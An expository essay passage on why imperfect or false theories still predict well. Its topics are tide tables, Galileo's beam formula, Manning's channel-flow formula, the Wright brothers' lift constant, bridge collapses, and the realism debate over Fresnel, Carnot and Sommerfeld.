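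Fitting is easy once the periods are known, because each component has only two unknowns, its amplitude and phase, and ordinary algebra can find them. The record must still be long enough to separate components with similar periods. M₂ and S₂ look alike over a day or two, so an analyst needs about 15 days of measurements to tell them apart reliably, and months for some other pairs.

Thomson and Edward Roberts used machines to add up the cosines, with a separate mechanism for each component; Roberts's machine had 20. The method first succeeded in tables for Indian ports, starting with those for 1880, and then spread. A century later, a pocket calculator could do the sums. Bonnot and Simon (1984) describe French tables that let users predict the tides at 855 ports for any date from October 1582 to February 2100.

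Gravitational theory improved tide prediction by identifying which components to expect and giving their exact periods, so analysts could predict tides for many years from a short record. They still had to fit constants using measurements from each port, and the old rule used by sailors had also required local measurements.

### What the tables leave out

The harmonic formula does not account for weather. Low air pressure lets the sea rise, and wind can pile water up against a coast, causing a storm surge. Lubbock found that when the barometer at Liverpool fell by 0.91 inches, the tide rose 10.1 inches higher. At London, a fall of 0.9 inches added 6.3 inches. If only pressure mattered and the sea had time to adjust fully, a one-inch fall in the barometer would raise the water by about 13 inches. Tide tables printed a year ahead cannot include this correction because it requires a weather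 forecast.

The constants can also go out of date. Dredging a channel from 8 to 10 metres raises the speed of a long wave in it by about 12 per cent, so on this simple estimate a tide travelling 50 kilometres up the channel would arrive 10 minutes sooner. Lubbock looked for such an effect after old London Bridge was removed between 1832 and 1834. The result was unclear, because high water had come about ten minutes earlier in 1821 than in 1804 and had since returned almost to its 1804 time. He thought such unexplained drifts made very accurate predictions impossible. A rise in sea level changes Z directly and can change the other constants by making the water deeper. These changes do not affect the astronomical periods, so the constants can be updated by measuring the tide again and refitting them.

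Recent machine-learning work deals mostly with the part of the water level that remains after subtracting the tide. *Flo* (2026) presents a model that predicts this residual hourly on a 4-kilometre grid across the North, Norwegian and Barents Seas. Most earlier models of this kind gave predictions only at chosen locations. The new model's developers checked it for 2010 to 2018 against 98 water-level stations and a reconstruction by a conventional numerical model, which solves equations for the moving water. They describe outperforming the numerical model as a goal for future work.

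Other researchers keep the numerical model and train a network to correct it. *StormNet* (2026) forecasts the offsets in storm-surge predictions, and *HURRI-GAN* (2026) aims to extend corrections for hurricanes to places without gauges. A few projects apply networks directly to tide-gauge records. *GTS_Forecaster* (2025) compares several network designs and finds that the best one depends on how far ahead they predict. But it compares the networks with each other, which doesn't show whether any of them would improve on the harmonic tables.

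## How can engineering formulas work with the wrong physics, and when do they fail?

The first published formula for the strength of a beam, in Galileo's *Two New Sciences* (1638), came from a wrong theory. It predicts that a rectangular beam is three times as strong as it really is, but French engineers still relied on it in the 1790s. Engineers could use it because a single breaking test corrects the error for beams with the same kind of shape as the one tested.

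### Galileo's beam

Galileo imagined a beam that sticks out from a wall and carries a weight W at its free end. Let b be the beam's width, h its depth and L its length, and let σ be the strength of the material, meaning the pull on each unit of area that breaks it. Galileo assumed that the breaking beam turns about its lower edge, where it meets the wall, and that every fibre across the break pulls with the full strength σ. The fibres' total pull is then σbh. On average they lie h/2 above the lower edge, so their turning effect, or moment, is

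σbh × h/2 = σbh²/2

The beam breaks when the moment of the weight, WL, reaches this value.

In a real beam, the bending stretches the upper fibres and squeezes the lower ones. A layer halfway down, the neutral axis, keeps its length. Elastic theory assumes that the stress in a fibre is proportional to its stretch, so the stress rises steadily from zero at the neutral axis to σ at the top, with an equal compression at the bottom. The upper half has an area of bh/2 and an average stress of σ/2, which gives a pull of σbh/4. The lower half pushes with the same force. These two forces act 2h/3 apart, so the moment is

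σbh/4 × 2h/3 = σbh²/6

This is a third of Galileo's value. But strength depends on size in the same way in both formulas: doubling the width doubles the strength, and doubling the depth quadruples it. Galileo also reached three conclusions that match the results of elastic theory. A ruler carries more on its edge than on its flat side, in the ratio of its width to its thickness. The strength of a cylinder grows as the cube of its diameter. And a carpenter could saw a beam of this kind to a parabolic outline, removing a third of its weight, without weakening it.

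A user can therefore correct the factor of 3 without knowing about it. Suppose a bar 20 millimetres square and 1 metre long breaks under a weight of 80 newtons. Galileo's formula then gives the material a strength of 20 newtons per square millimetre, a third of the true value of 60. Using 20 in the same formula gives a breaking load of 2,500 newtons for a beam 50 millimetres wide, 100 millimetres deep and 2 metres long. Elastic theory gives the same load using the true strength.

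Engineers worked in much this way. Tardini's *Evaluating the Load-Bearing Capacity of Wood Elements in Early 19th-Century France* reconstructs a 1793 calculation for a timber bridge. The engineer knew that a small beam 2 inches square had broken under 185.5 pounds, and he allowed it 22 pounds in service. His bridge beam was 12 inches wide and 30 deep, so its width times its depth squared (bh²) was 1,350 times as large, and he allowed it 1,350 × 22 = 29,700 pounds. He forgot to adjust for the different length and supports. The mistake happened to be on the safe side, because the rule applied correctly would have allowed about twice as much.

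Jean Henri Hassenfratz published 20 tables of strengths for oak beams in 1804, all calculated from load = k × bh²/L with one fitted constant, k. Tardini shows that his k implies a strength of about 75 newtons per square millimetre if elastic theory is right. A follower of Galileo would have inferred a strength of 25 from the same k, but the tables would have been the same because they depend only on k and the beam's dimensions.

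Galileo's formula fails when the strength comes from a different kind of test. An engineer who pulls a rod of the material apart measures its true strength, 60. With that value, the formula predicts that the larger beam above will carry 7,500 newtons, but the beam breaks at 2,500.

People noticed that beams broke too early. *The history of the theory of beam bending* (2008), an engineer's blog series, describes an alternative that the French physicist Edme Mariotte published in 1686. Mariotte first kept the lower edge as the turning point but let the stress fall steadily from σ at the top to zero at that edge, which gives σbh²/3. He then correctly moved the neutral axis to the middle, but an error in his calculation again gave σbh²/3, twice the correct value. Antoine Parent derived the correct value, σbh²/6, in 1713.

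Whewell wrote that mathematicians generally adopted the neutral axis once Mariotte had pointed it out, because it was so obviously right. Engineering textbooks did not follow. Around 1800 the standard text of the École Polytechnique in Paris still gave Galileo's ½ for stone and Mariotte's ⅓ for wood, because these matched the tests better than Parent's ⅙. The second part of *The history of the theory of beam bending* finds this odd, since stone is brittle and ought to follow Parent's formula closely. It offers two possible explanations. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb, who tested stone in the 1770s, may have worked out its strength from bending tests using Galileo's formula, in which case the ½ was bound to fit. Or his pull tests may have broken the stone too soon because of how the apparatus gripped it. Either way, engineers favored two false formulas over the correct one for about a century.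 In lecture notes printed in 1826, Claude-Louis Navier finally put the correct formula into a form that they could use.

### Changing the shape

A breaking test on a solid square bar corrects Galileo's formula for solid rectangular beams of every size, but not for other shapes. The table gives each beam's section modulus, the number that multiplies σ to give the breaking moment. All the beams have an outer side or diameter of 1. The calibrated column is Galileo's value divided by 3.

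| Cross-section | Galileo, calibrated | Elastic theory | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid square | 0.167 | 0.167 | none |
| Square box, inner side 0.8 | 0.060 | 0.098 | 39% too low |
| Solid round bar | 0.131 | 0.098 | 33% too high |
| Solid square, turned on its corner | 0.236 | 0.118 | 100% too high |

For the box, the walls have an area of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so Galileo's reasoning gives a pull of 0.36σ acting at an average height of 0.5. The bending strength is therefore 0.18σ, or 0.060σ after calibration. Elastic theory gives (1 − 0.8⁴)/6 = 0.098σ. Galileo assumed that every fibre pulls equally hard, so his reasoning predicts that removing 64 per cent of the wood removes 64 per cent of the strength. The loss is only 41 per cent, because the fibres near the middle of a real beam contribute little to its strength.

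Using the formula to design a box beam would waste material, but the beam would be safe. Using it for a square beam turned on its corner could be unsafe, because the formula predicts that turning the beam makes it 41 per cent stronger, when it actually makes it 29 per cent weaker.

Galileo ended his discussion of beams by applying his theory to hollow shapes, such as the bones of birds and stalks of straw. He argued that a tube is stronger than a solid cylinder of the same length and weight in the ratio of their diameters. The tube is stronger, but by more than he calculated. If its inner diameter is d and its outer diameter D, elastic theory multiplies his ratio by 1 + (d/D)². For d/D = 0.8 this is 1.64, so his ratio was 39 per cent too low. In a footnote to Galilei's *Dialogues Concerning Two New Sciences*, the translators Henry Crew and Alfonso de Salvio explain his error about the fibres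 and add that it doesn't spoil his later results, which deal only with proportions. They are right about solid beams, but the error does affect his result for tubes.

Testing a box beam would give a new constant, which would work for other box beams with the same proportions. But an engineer couldn't tell from Galileo's formula that changing from a solid beam to a hollow one requires a new test, while changing the width does not.

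### Manning's formula for flowing water

Galileo had a false mechanism, but the formula that engineers commonly use for the speed of water in rivers, canals and part-full sewers came with no mechanism at all. The French engineer Philippe Gauckler proposed it in 1867 and the Irish engineer Robert Manning arrived at it again in 1890, both by fitting measurements. In metric units it is

V = (1/n) R^(2/3) S^(1/2)

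V is the average speed and S is the slope. R, the hydraulic radius, is the area of the water's cross-section divided by the length of bed and bank that the water touches. The constant n represents roughness.

Take a concrete channel 3 metres wide, with water 1 metre deep and a fall of 1 metre per kilometre. The area is 3 square metres and the water touches 5 metres of concrete, so R = 0.6. With n = 0.013, a usual value for concrete,

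V = (1/0.013) × 0.6^(2/3) × 0.001^(1/2) ≈ 1.73 metres a second

and the channel carries about 5.2 cubic metres a second. If weeds and stones raised n to 0.03, the speed would fall to 0.75 metres a second.

The constant n represents more than the texture of the bed. *Bottom friction models for shallow water equations* (2018) lists plants, bends, changes of width, turbulence and moving sediment among the effects n has to represent. An engineer who fits n to measurements from one stretch of river therefore measures the combined effect of all these, and cannot assume that the value will hold after a flood tears out the plants.

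The exponent of R turned out to have a physical meaning. Albert Strickler, using different data, had found that friction in rough channels and pipes varies as (r/R)^(1/3), where r is the size of the bumps on the wall. *Rough-conduit flows and the existence of fully developed turbulence* notes that Strickler's ⅓ follows from Manning's ⅔ by comparing dimensions. It credits Gustavo Gioia and Fabián Bombardelli, whose *Scaling and Similarity in Rough Channel Flows* (2002) linked Manning's formula to the theory of turbulence. Gioia and Pinaki Chakraborty later extended the idea to pipes in *Turbulent Friction in Rough Pipes and the Energy Spectrum*.

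In outline, the argument is this. Water flowing steadily downhill must lose as much momentum to the bed as gravity supplies, which for each unit of bed area is proportional to gRS, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The swirls of water that carry momentum down among the bumps are about as large as the bumps. Andrei Kolmogorov's theory of turbulence makes the speed of a swirl proportional to the cube root of its size, so these swirls move at about V(r/R)^(1/3). The momentum they carry to the bed is proportional to V times that speed. Setting the two equal gives

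V²(r/R)^(1/3) ∝ gRS, and so V ∝ √g × R^(2/3) S^(1/2) / r^(1/6)

These are Manning's exponents. The last factor also shows that n in a plain rough channel grows as the sixth root of the size of the bumps, so bumps ten times as large raise n by only about 47 per cent.

Gioia and Bombardelli knew the exponent before they derived it, so the agreement is less impressive than a prediction would have been. But similar reasoning covers flows that Manning's formula does not. *Roughness-induced critical phenomena in a turbulent flow* reports that Gioia and Chakraborty also reproduced the friction of smooth pipes and the dip in friction between smooth and rough flow.

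The derivation also shows the limits of Manning's formula, because it assumes bumps large enough to stir the water themselves. In a smooth channel, friction depends instead on the Reynolds number, which compares the water's speed and depth with its viscosity (*Addressing bedload flux variability due to grain shape effects*, 2024). Putting that rule into the same balance makes V proportional to R^(5/7) S^(4/7). These exponents are so close to Manning's that it would be hard to distinguish the two formulas using measurements over a narrow range. But if the slope becomes 100 times steeper, Manning's formula predicts that the flow will be 10 times faster, while the smooth-channel formula predicts about 14 times. A film of rain flowing across a road without turbulence is even further outside the range of Manning's formula. Halving the film's depth cuts its speed to a quarter, while Manning's formula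 predicts 63 per cent of the original speed.

### The Wright brothers and a wrong constant

A formula can also have the right form and a badly measured constant. In 1900, people designing flying machines calculated lift in pounds as

L = k × A × V² × C

where A is the wing's area in square feet, V the speed of the air in miles an hour and C a lift coefficient for the wing's shape and angle. The constant k is the force on each square foot of a flat plate facing a wind of 1 mile an hour. Designers called it Smeaton's coefficient, after the eighteenth-century English engineer John Smeaton, and used 0.005. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says that others had derived this value from his data, and that it had stood for almost 150 years.

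Wilbur and Orville Wright used it for their first two gliders. According to NASA, they designed the 1901 glider to lift its own 100 pounds and a 150-pound pilot when flown as a kite in a 15-mile-an-hour wind at an angle of 5°. It could barely lift itself, even at a much steeper angle. Their measurements fitted a coefficient of about 0.0033, and NASA gives the modern value as 0.00326.

The wrong constant explains only part of the missing lift. It would have cut the lift to two thirds of the prediction, but NASA reports that the glider developed only one third. The remaining factor of about 2 had to come from elsewhere in the formula. *The Wright Story* explains that the brothers also suspected the lift coefficients, which they had taken from the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal. Lilienthal had measured wings of a different shape from theirs. If the Wrights had lowered k until the formula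 matched their glider, they would have got about 0.0017, a value that would have misled them as soon as they changed the wing. Instead, they built a wind tunnel in the autumn of 1901 and measured many small wings.

In modern aerodynamics, k is half the density of the air times the drag coefficient of a flat plate (about 1.28), converted for units. At sea level this comes to 0.0033. So k is not really a constant, because air is thinner on a mountain or a hot day.

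An error of this size could persist partly because it did little harm in other work. Someone who overestimates the force of the wind builds a tower that is too strong, but a glider designer who makes the same mistake builds wings that are too small.

### Four bridges

Engineers test a formula most severely when they use it to build something bigger. In 1977 Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published an influential study of structural accidents. According to Brady's *the 30 year failure cycle*, they examined 143 accidents and found a pattern in a few famous bridges. They concluded that each engineer had provided the strength that accepted practice required, and that each bridge fell "because of the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". An effect that had been too small to matter in early bridges of the type became the main threat as the bridges grew.

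The Dee Bridge in Chester shows the pattern. Railway engineers of the 1840s joined cast-iron beams end to end and reinforced them with wrought-iron ties. Henry Petroski, in American Scientist (2004), says that founders did not usually cast beams longer than about 30 feet, and that the Dee Bridge, the longest of its type, spanned almost 100 feet. The government's inspector disliked the design, but virtually admitted that he had passed it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. The bridge collapsed in 1847, just after workmen had added gravel to the roadbed. Brady attributes the collapse to sideways buckling of the beams, which the ties made worse by squeezing them.

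Length matters so much because, for a given cross-section, the load that breaks a beam by simple bending is inversely proportional to its length, but the load at its middle that makes it buckle sideways is inversely proportional to the square of its length. If a 30-foot beam needed three times its breaking load to buckle, nobody testing it would see it buckle. At 90 feet the two loads would be equal, and at 100 feet the beam would buckle first, at 90 per cent of the load that the bending formula allows.

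The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State was a later failure of this kind. Winds had wrecked several early suspension bridges, and in the 1850s John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, was stiffening his decks with trusses and extra cables. These worked so well that designers stopped worrying about wind and gradually left the stiffening out. Tacoma Narrows opened in 1940 with a main span of 2,800 feet and a deck weighing less than 6,000 pounds a foot, compared with 31,000 for New York's George Washington Bridge. It was also less than half as wide relative to its length as the George Washington. The deck began to oscillate, and later that year it broke apart in a wind of 42 miles an hour. The official investigation found that the design had followed accepted practice.

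Calculations for a steady wind left out how a bridge deck's movement changes the air's forces on it. A heavy, stiff deck hardly moves, so the omission does no harm there.

The other two bridges are less clear examples of a good rule applied beyond its limits. The Quebec Bridge fell in 1907 during construction when members under compression buckled, killing 75 of the 86 workers on it. Its span of 1,800 feet would have been a record, but only by about 100 feet, and a royal commission also blamed a disorganised project whose chief engineer never visited the site. The Tay Bridge in Scotland, which fell in a storm in 1879 with a train on it, is more an example of bad work. Petroski points out that none of its spans was longer than engineers had built before. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force that might have struck it that night, and the president of the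 court of inquiry called it badly designed, badly built and badly maintained.

### Were the cases picked to fit?

Sibly and Walker chose four bridges out of 143 accidents, already knowing how each had ended. Anyone who searches that many accidents for a pattern is likely to find some that fit it. Because they studied collapses, they also left out bold designs that survived, such as the George Washington Bridge, which nearly doubled the world's longest span when it opened in 1931 and is still in use. We would need to count those designs too to judge how dangerous it is to stretch a rule.

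The best-known part of the study, the interval between failures, is also its weakest. The four failures came about 30 years apart, and two more big bridges, in Wales and Australia, fell in 1970. Sibly and Walker offered the interval only as a point for discussion, suggesting that it might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the last. In the early 1990s Petroski went further and speculated that a dramatic failure was due around 2000, most probably of a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables fixed to towers.

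No such bridge fell. Petroski instead counted two footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, which the authorities closed in 1999 and 2000 because they swayed so much under walkers. Neither collapsed, and he chose them after the event. He left out the Minneapolis bridge that collapsed in 2007, on the grounds that its steel plates were simply too thin. Because he had so much freedom to choose which cases counted, there is almost no evidence for the 30-year cycle.

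The mechanism is better supported than the cycle because it doesn't depend on counting bridges. Anyone can check that buckling becomes more important as a beam gets longer, and that a light deck moves more in the wind. The footbridges also illustrate it. People push sideways at half the frequency of their steps, and designers had ignored this force because it had never mattered. When the bridges began to sway, walkers fell into step to keep their balance, which made the swaying worse.

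These cases show that a successful rule can fail in this way, but not that most failures happen like this. *Learning from failure*, a guide from Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, lists more ordinary causes that recur in major accidents, including calculation mistakes, poor checking and indifference to warning signs. INSDAG, an Indian institute for steel construction, offers a different explanation even for the Dee Bridge, attributing its failure to a very low factor of safety.

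### How engineers use such formulas safely

The oldest protection is the factor of safety, the predicted breaking load divided by the load the engineer allows. The 1793 calculation used a factor of about 8. In 1802 Jean-Baptiste Rondelet told users of his tables of timber strengths to strike off the last digit, which gave a factor of 10, and Navier also used 10. This margin covers weak timber and careless building, and it can also cover wrong physics. An engineer who put the strength from a pull test into Galileo's formula and allowed a tenth of the predicted load would still have a true factor of safety of more than 3. With a factor of 2, he would allow one and a half times the load the beam could carry.

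A fixed safety factor protects less well against an effect that grows with size. Suppose the builder of the imaginary iron beam always limits the load to a quarter of what would break it in bending. At 30 feet he has a margin of 4. At 100 feet the margin is 3.6 because the beam would buckle first, and at 200 feet it is only 1.8, though his calculations still show 4. He can't tell this from the bridges he has already built, since a bridge with a margin of 1.8 stands up just as well as one with a margin of 4. Designers also tend to reduce the margin. The Open University's *Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge failure* describes how they gradually did so in the years before 1940, for economy and elegance.

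Engineers also state the range over which a formula has worked, but they have to state it in the right quantities. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was 700 feet shorter than the George Washington Bridge, so its length was well within experience, but its weight and narrowness were not. The useful quantities are often ratios, such as the Reynolds number for water in a channel or, for aircraft, the Mach number, which is the speed divided by the speed of sound. Benson, in an educational guide for NASA, warns against measuring a wing's lift coefficient at 200 miles an hour and using it at twice the speed of sound, where the air's compression changes the physics. To choose the right ratios, engineers have to know at least which effects compete, even if nobody can calculate them.

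Tests on small models have the same requirement. Galileo's results on proportions show why an exact copy can mislead. If a builder makes a beam ten times larger in every direction, its weight grows 1,000 times and acts on an arm ten times longer, so the bending moment grows 10,000 times, while the beam's strength grows only 1,000 times. A model that could carry five times its own weight would therefore collapse at full size. Peterson (2002) traces how Galileo drew such conclusions from his beam, including his remarks about the size of animals. These conclusions are correct for solid beams because the false factor cancels out of every comparison.

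A full-size test can also miss the effect that matters. Before the Passerelle Solferino opened, its builders had 150 people dance on it to a beat chosen to reveal any tendency to vibrate. It still swayed on its first day as people walked on it.

Engineers can learn from records of past failures about effects that nobody would think to test. Before he designed his own suspension bridges, Roebling studied those that the wind had destroyed. Robert Stephenson, the engineer responsible for the Dee Bridge, said that nothing taught young engineers more than the records of accidents and repairs. The Institution of Civil Engineers' guide describes a modern scheme that publishes engineers' reports of failures anonymously, so that they can admit mistakes.

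Such records are useful only while designers remember which parts they explain. Twentieth-century designers could see Roebling's diagonal cables on the Brooklyn Bridge but considered them redundant. By the late 1930s several new suspension bridges were moving in the wind, and engineers were adding cables to steady them without agreeing on where the cables should go.

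## Why would a false theory give true predictions?

A breaking test corrected Galileo's beam formula, so its success is easy to explain. A false theory's correct answer to a new question is harder to explain. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a Paris Academy of Sciences competition with an essay that treated light as waves in the ether, a medium that does not exist. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Poisson thought this counted against the theory. Another judge, François Arago, tried the experiment and found the spot.

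### The miracle argument and Laudan's list

Scientific realists hold that the success of a mature theory is good evidence that it is at least roughly true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave their best-known argument in 1975, when he wrote that realism is the only philosophy that "doesn't make the success of science a miracle". It can be set out like this:

1. Scientific theories make many accurate predictions.
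2. If the theories were roughly true, we would expect this.
3. If they were not, it would be an extraordinary coincidence.
4. So the theories are probably roughly true.

Premise 3 is the doubtful one. A theory built to match a fact will match it whether or not the theory is true. Realists therefore usually rely on novel predictions, meaning predictions of facts that nobody used to build the theory. In *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment*, Alai (2021) states the argument in terms of predictions that are both novel and risky.

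Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, replied with examples from history. His argument is roughly this:

1. A theory cannot be roughly true if the main things it describes do not exist.
2. Many past theories were successful although the main things they described do not exist.
3. So success is not a reliable sign that a theory is roughly true.

His list includes the ether, the four bodily fluids of ancient medicine, phlogiston (a substance that burning things supposedly gave off) and caloric (a fluid that supposedly made things hot). He guessed that for every successful past theory about things that exist, one could find six successful theories about things that do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes a further step, the pessimistic induction: since scientists abandoned so many successful theories, they will probably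 abandon today's too.

Laudan did not base his figure of six to one on an actual count, and he set a low standard for success. A theory qualified if it had worked well and explained a fair range of things, so the theory of the four fluids made his list without any striking prediction. Díez, Recio and Carman (2022), in *Does Explaining Past Success Require (Enough) Retention?*, report that realists shortened the list by requiring mature science and novel predictions, but accepted that caloric and the ether had to stay on it. Laudan also gave examples of unsuccessful theories about things that do exist, such as the atomic theory of the eighteenth century, which did so badly that most chemists gave it up.

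### Fresnel's reflection equations

Fresnel derived his equations for reflection from glass in 1823. The simplest case is light that vibrates parallel to the surface. Let the arriving wave have a height of 1, the reflected wave r and the wave inside the glass t. Let i and j be the angles that the rays in air and glass make with a line perpendicular to the surface. Fresnel assumed that

- the ether on one side of the surface does not slip along the ether on the other, so 1 + r = t
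- no energy disappears at the surface
- the ether is equally stiff in air and glass but denser in glass.

The last two assumptions together give

(1 − r²) cot i = t² cot j

Dividing this by the first equation leaves (1 − r) cot i = (1 + r) cot j, and therefore

r = −sin(i − j) / sin(i + j)

The square of r is the fraction of the light that the glass reflects. For ordinary glass this is 4 per cent when the light arrives head-on and about 9 per cent at 45°.

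Physicists now get the same equation from James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. The electric field replaces the motion of the ether, and its component along the surface must also be the same on both sides. Energy is still conserved. Permittivity, which measures how strongly a material responds to an electric field, replaces the ether's density. Each of Fresnel's assumptions has a true counterpart, so the algebra is the same.

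However, Fresnel got the right equations only because he didn't treat the ether consistently as an elastic solid. When light vibrates in the other direction, partly towards and away from the surface, his equations make that part of the ether's motion 2.25 times as large just outside the glass as just inside. An elastic solid moving this way would tear or overlap at the surface, but that part of the electric field does jump by a factor of 2.25. In the 1830s George Green treated the ether consistently as an elastic solid and got a different equation for this case, which was wrong.

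Fresnel's equations also gave results that he had not built into them. Light inside glass cannot escape if it meets the surface at too shallow an angle, and the equations then contain the square root of a negative number. Fresnel guessed that this represented a delay in the reflected wave. He calculated that two reflections at 54°37′ inside a certain kind of glass would turn light vibrating along a suitably aligned line into light whose direction of vibration rotates. Glass blocks cut to this design have that effect. He already knew that reflection inside glass affected such light, but the angle was a new prediction.

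The bright spot depended on even less of the theory. Every point on the edge of the disc is the same distance from the centre of the shadow, so waves passing the edge arrive there in step and add up. Any kind of wave would do this, whatever it was made of.

### Carnot's heat engine

Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, asked in 1824 how much work an engine can get from a given amount of heat. He thought heat was caloric, a substance that could not be created or destroyed. In his theory, caloric drove a steam engine by falling from the hot boiler to the cold condenser, much as falling water drives a water wheel.

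Carnot imagined an ideal engine that can also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the condenser to the boiler. Suppose it takes 100 joules of heat from the boiler and does 20 joules of work, while a better engine does 30 joules of work with the same heat. Carnot would use 20 of those joules to run the ideal engine backwards, putting all 100 joules of caloric back in the boiler and leaving 10 joules of work that came from nothing. Since perpetual motion is impossible, so is the better engine. The limit must therefore be the same for every ideal engine working between the same two temperatures, whether it uses steam, air or anything else.

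The conclusion is right, but the proof is wrong, because an engine converts some of the heat into work. If the better engine takes 100 joules from the boiler and turns 30 into work, only 70 reach the condenser. The ideal engine, running backwards, takes 80 joules from the condenser, adds 20 joules of work and returns 100 to the boiler. Together, the two engines leave the boiler unchanged, take 10 joules from the condenser and produce 10 joules of net work. Energy is conserved, so the impossibility of creating energy no longer rules out the better engine.

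Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson repaired the argument around 1850 with a new principle, now called the second law of thermodynamics. In one version, no engine can do work just by cooling a single body. The imaginary pair of engines would do exactly that, so Carnot's limit survives. In modern terms, the largest fraction of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. A boiler at 160°C and a condenser at 40°C give 1 − 313/433, or 28 per cent. Carnot knew that the limit depended only on the two temperatures, but he did not have this formula.

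Carnot's theory led to a novel prediction while its users still believed that heat was indestructible. In 1849 William Thomson's brother James pointed out that water expands as it freezes and can lift a weight. If pressure did not change the freezing point, an engine could do work this way without any difference in temperature, which Carnot had ruled out. James concluded that pressure must lower the freezing point and calculated a drop of about 0.0075°C per atmosphere. William measured an effect of that size the following year.

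The mistake about heat hardly affected this figure. With a temperature difference of only 0.0075°C, an ideal engine turns about 0.003 per cent of the heat into work, so treating the heat as indestructible is almost correct. The same mistake causes a large error in calculating how much heat reaches the condenser of the engine at 160°C. Carnot's theory predicts that all the heat reaches the condenser in an ideal engine, but the true figure is 72 per cent.

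### Sommerfeld's electron orbits

Arnold Sommerfeld's theory of the hydrogen atom is probably the hardest case for realists. Hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths. Niels Bohr explained these in 1913 by supposing that the atom's single electron can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, each with its own energy, and that the atom emits light when the electron drops from one orbit to another. Up close, each line in hydrogen's spectrum is a group of lines very close together, which physicists call the fine structure.

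Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, sets out how Sommerfeld derived a formula for it in 1916. He assumed that the electron follows an ellipse, like a planet, under the electrical pull of the nucleus. He allowed only some ellipses, using two rules, one for the motion around the nucleus and one for the motion towards and away from it. In each, the momentum added up over a complete cycle has to be a whole number times Planck's constant. Finally, he let the electron's mass grow with its speed, as relativity requires. The result for hydrogen is

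E = mc² / √(1 + α² / (p + √(k² − α²))²)

where E is the electron's energy, m its mass at rest and c the speed of light. The whole numbers k and p belong to the motion around the nucleus and the in-and-out motion, and α is a constant of about 1/137.

Without relativity, the energy depends only on the sum of k and p. A circle with k = 2 and p = 0 then has the same energy as an ellipse with k = 1 and p = 1. With relativity, the ellipse slowly turns, and the formula puts the two energies 0.000045 electronvolts apart. This splits hydrogen's red line, at 656 nanometres, into two lines about 0.016 nanometres apart.

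In 1928 Paul Dirac published a wave equation in which the electron has no orbit. His solution for hydrogen was only approximate, but later that year Charles Galton Darwin and Walter Gordon each solved the equation exactly and arrived at Sommerfeld's formula. Physicists attribute the fine structure to the electron's spin, a property that nobody had yet proposed in 1916.

The formula matches Dirac's theory perfectly, but it did not fully account for the spectrum. It gives the energies without determining which drops between them occur. Vickers cites the historian Helge Kragh, who counted six versions of the theory between 1916 and 1926 with different rules for these drops. None fitted the measured lines perfectly. The theory also failed for ordinary helium, which has two electrons. In 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford found that one of hydrogen's energy levels is really two, separated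 by about a tenth of the fine-structure gap. Dirac's theory does not predict this separation either.

Most physicists who have discussed the case think Sommerfeld was lucky. He used the wrong mechanics and left out the electron's spin, and the two errors cancelled. Stefan Keppeler worked this out in detail using a semiclassical theory, which combines classical orbits with quantum corrections. In that theory, the whole numbers in Sommerfeld's rules should be whole numbers plus a half. Correcting the rules without adding spin gives the wrong fine structure. Adding spin as well restores the right formula, because the two corrections either cancel or add up to a whole number.

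Vickers doubts that there are two separate errors to cancel, because nobody can remove the spin from Dirac's full theory and leave the rest intact. He argues instead that the old and new theories share a structure. In both, adding relativity introduces an extra turning motion, of the orbit in Sommerfeld's theory and of the spin in Dirac's, with the same effect on the angular momentum.

He has a better case for the simpler formula without relativity. For that formula, adding the halves to Sommerfeld's rules changes only the labels on the energy levels. Using circles instead of ellipses makes no difference either, because the energy depends only on the length of the ellipse. If many different pictures give the right energies, it is much less surprising that a false one did. For the full formula, Keppeler's explanation seems better supported, since he could show that making only one of the corrections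 gives a wrong answer.

### Can realists keep only the parts that worked?

Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos answered Laudan by giving up the idea that a successful prediction supports a whole theory. They separated the parts of a theory needed for the prediction from the parts that weren't, and held that only the needed parts have to be roughly true. Díez and colleagues say this commits a realist to three claims about any theory that makes a successful novel prediction. Some part of the theory must have produced the prediction, that part must be roughly true, and later theories must keep it, at least approximately. Historians can therefore test the view by checking whether later theories kept those parts.

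John Worrall proposed in 1989 that a successful theory's mathematical structure survives when the theory is replaced. On his view, Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about how its properties are related, so Maxwell could keep the equations and drop the mechanical picture. This fits the reflection equations very well. It also supports a much weaker conclusion than Putnam's argument seemed to, because a theory's success would tell us about its equations but little about what the world is made of.

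Carnot's proof is a harder case for the realist. Later physics kept the ban on perpetual motion and the reversible engine, but the proof also used the false premise that all the heat reaches the condenser. A realist can answer that a true premise could have replaced it, as Clausius and Thomson showed, but this is a weaker claim than that Carnot did not need the false one.

Timothy Lyons has collected cases in which false assumptions seem to have helped produce true predictions. In one, Kepler believed that a force from the Sun sweeps the planets around, and concluded that the Sun must rotate. Within a few years, astronomers watching sunspots found that it does. The prediction was vague, since the Sun could only rotate or not, but Kepler derived it from a false belief that is absent from Newton's theory.

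Kyle Stanford objects that if realists pick out the working parts of an old theory by checking which parts modern science has kept, they are bound to find that the working parts survived. Physicists at the time would have picked out different parts. Laudan cites Maxwell's remark that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Stanford argues that the idea of a light wave without a medium would have made no sense to scientists then.

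Vickers replies that he is recommending what people should have believed, whatever they did believe, and that a few physicists, such as Peter Debye, already doubted electron orbits. Carnot is a better example for his side, because notes he left at his death in 1832 show that he had come to reject the idea that heat is indestructible. But probably no one in 1916 could have said which features of Sommerfeld's orbits would reappear in Dirac's spin. Vickers argued in 2012 that the strategy of keeping only a theory's working parts almost certainly could not explain Sommerfeld's success.

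### Did Ptolemy make novel predictions?

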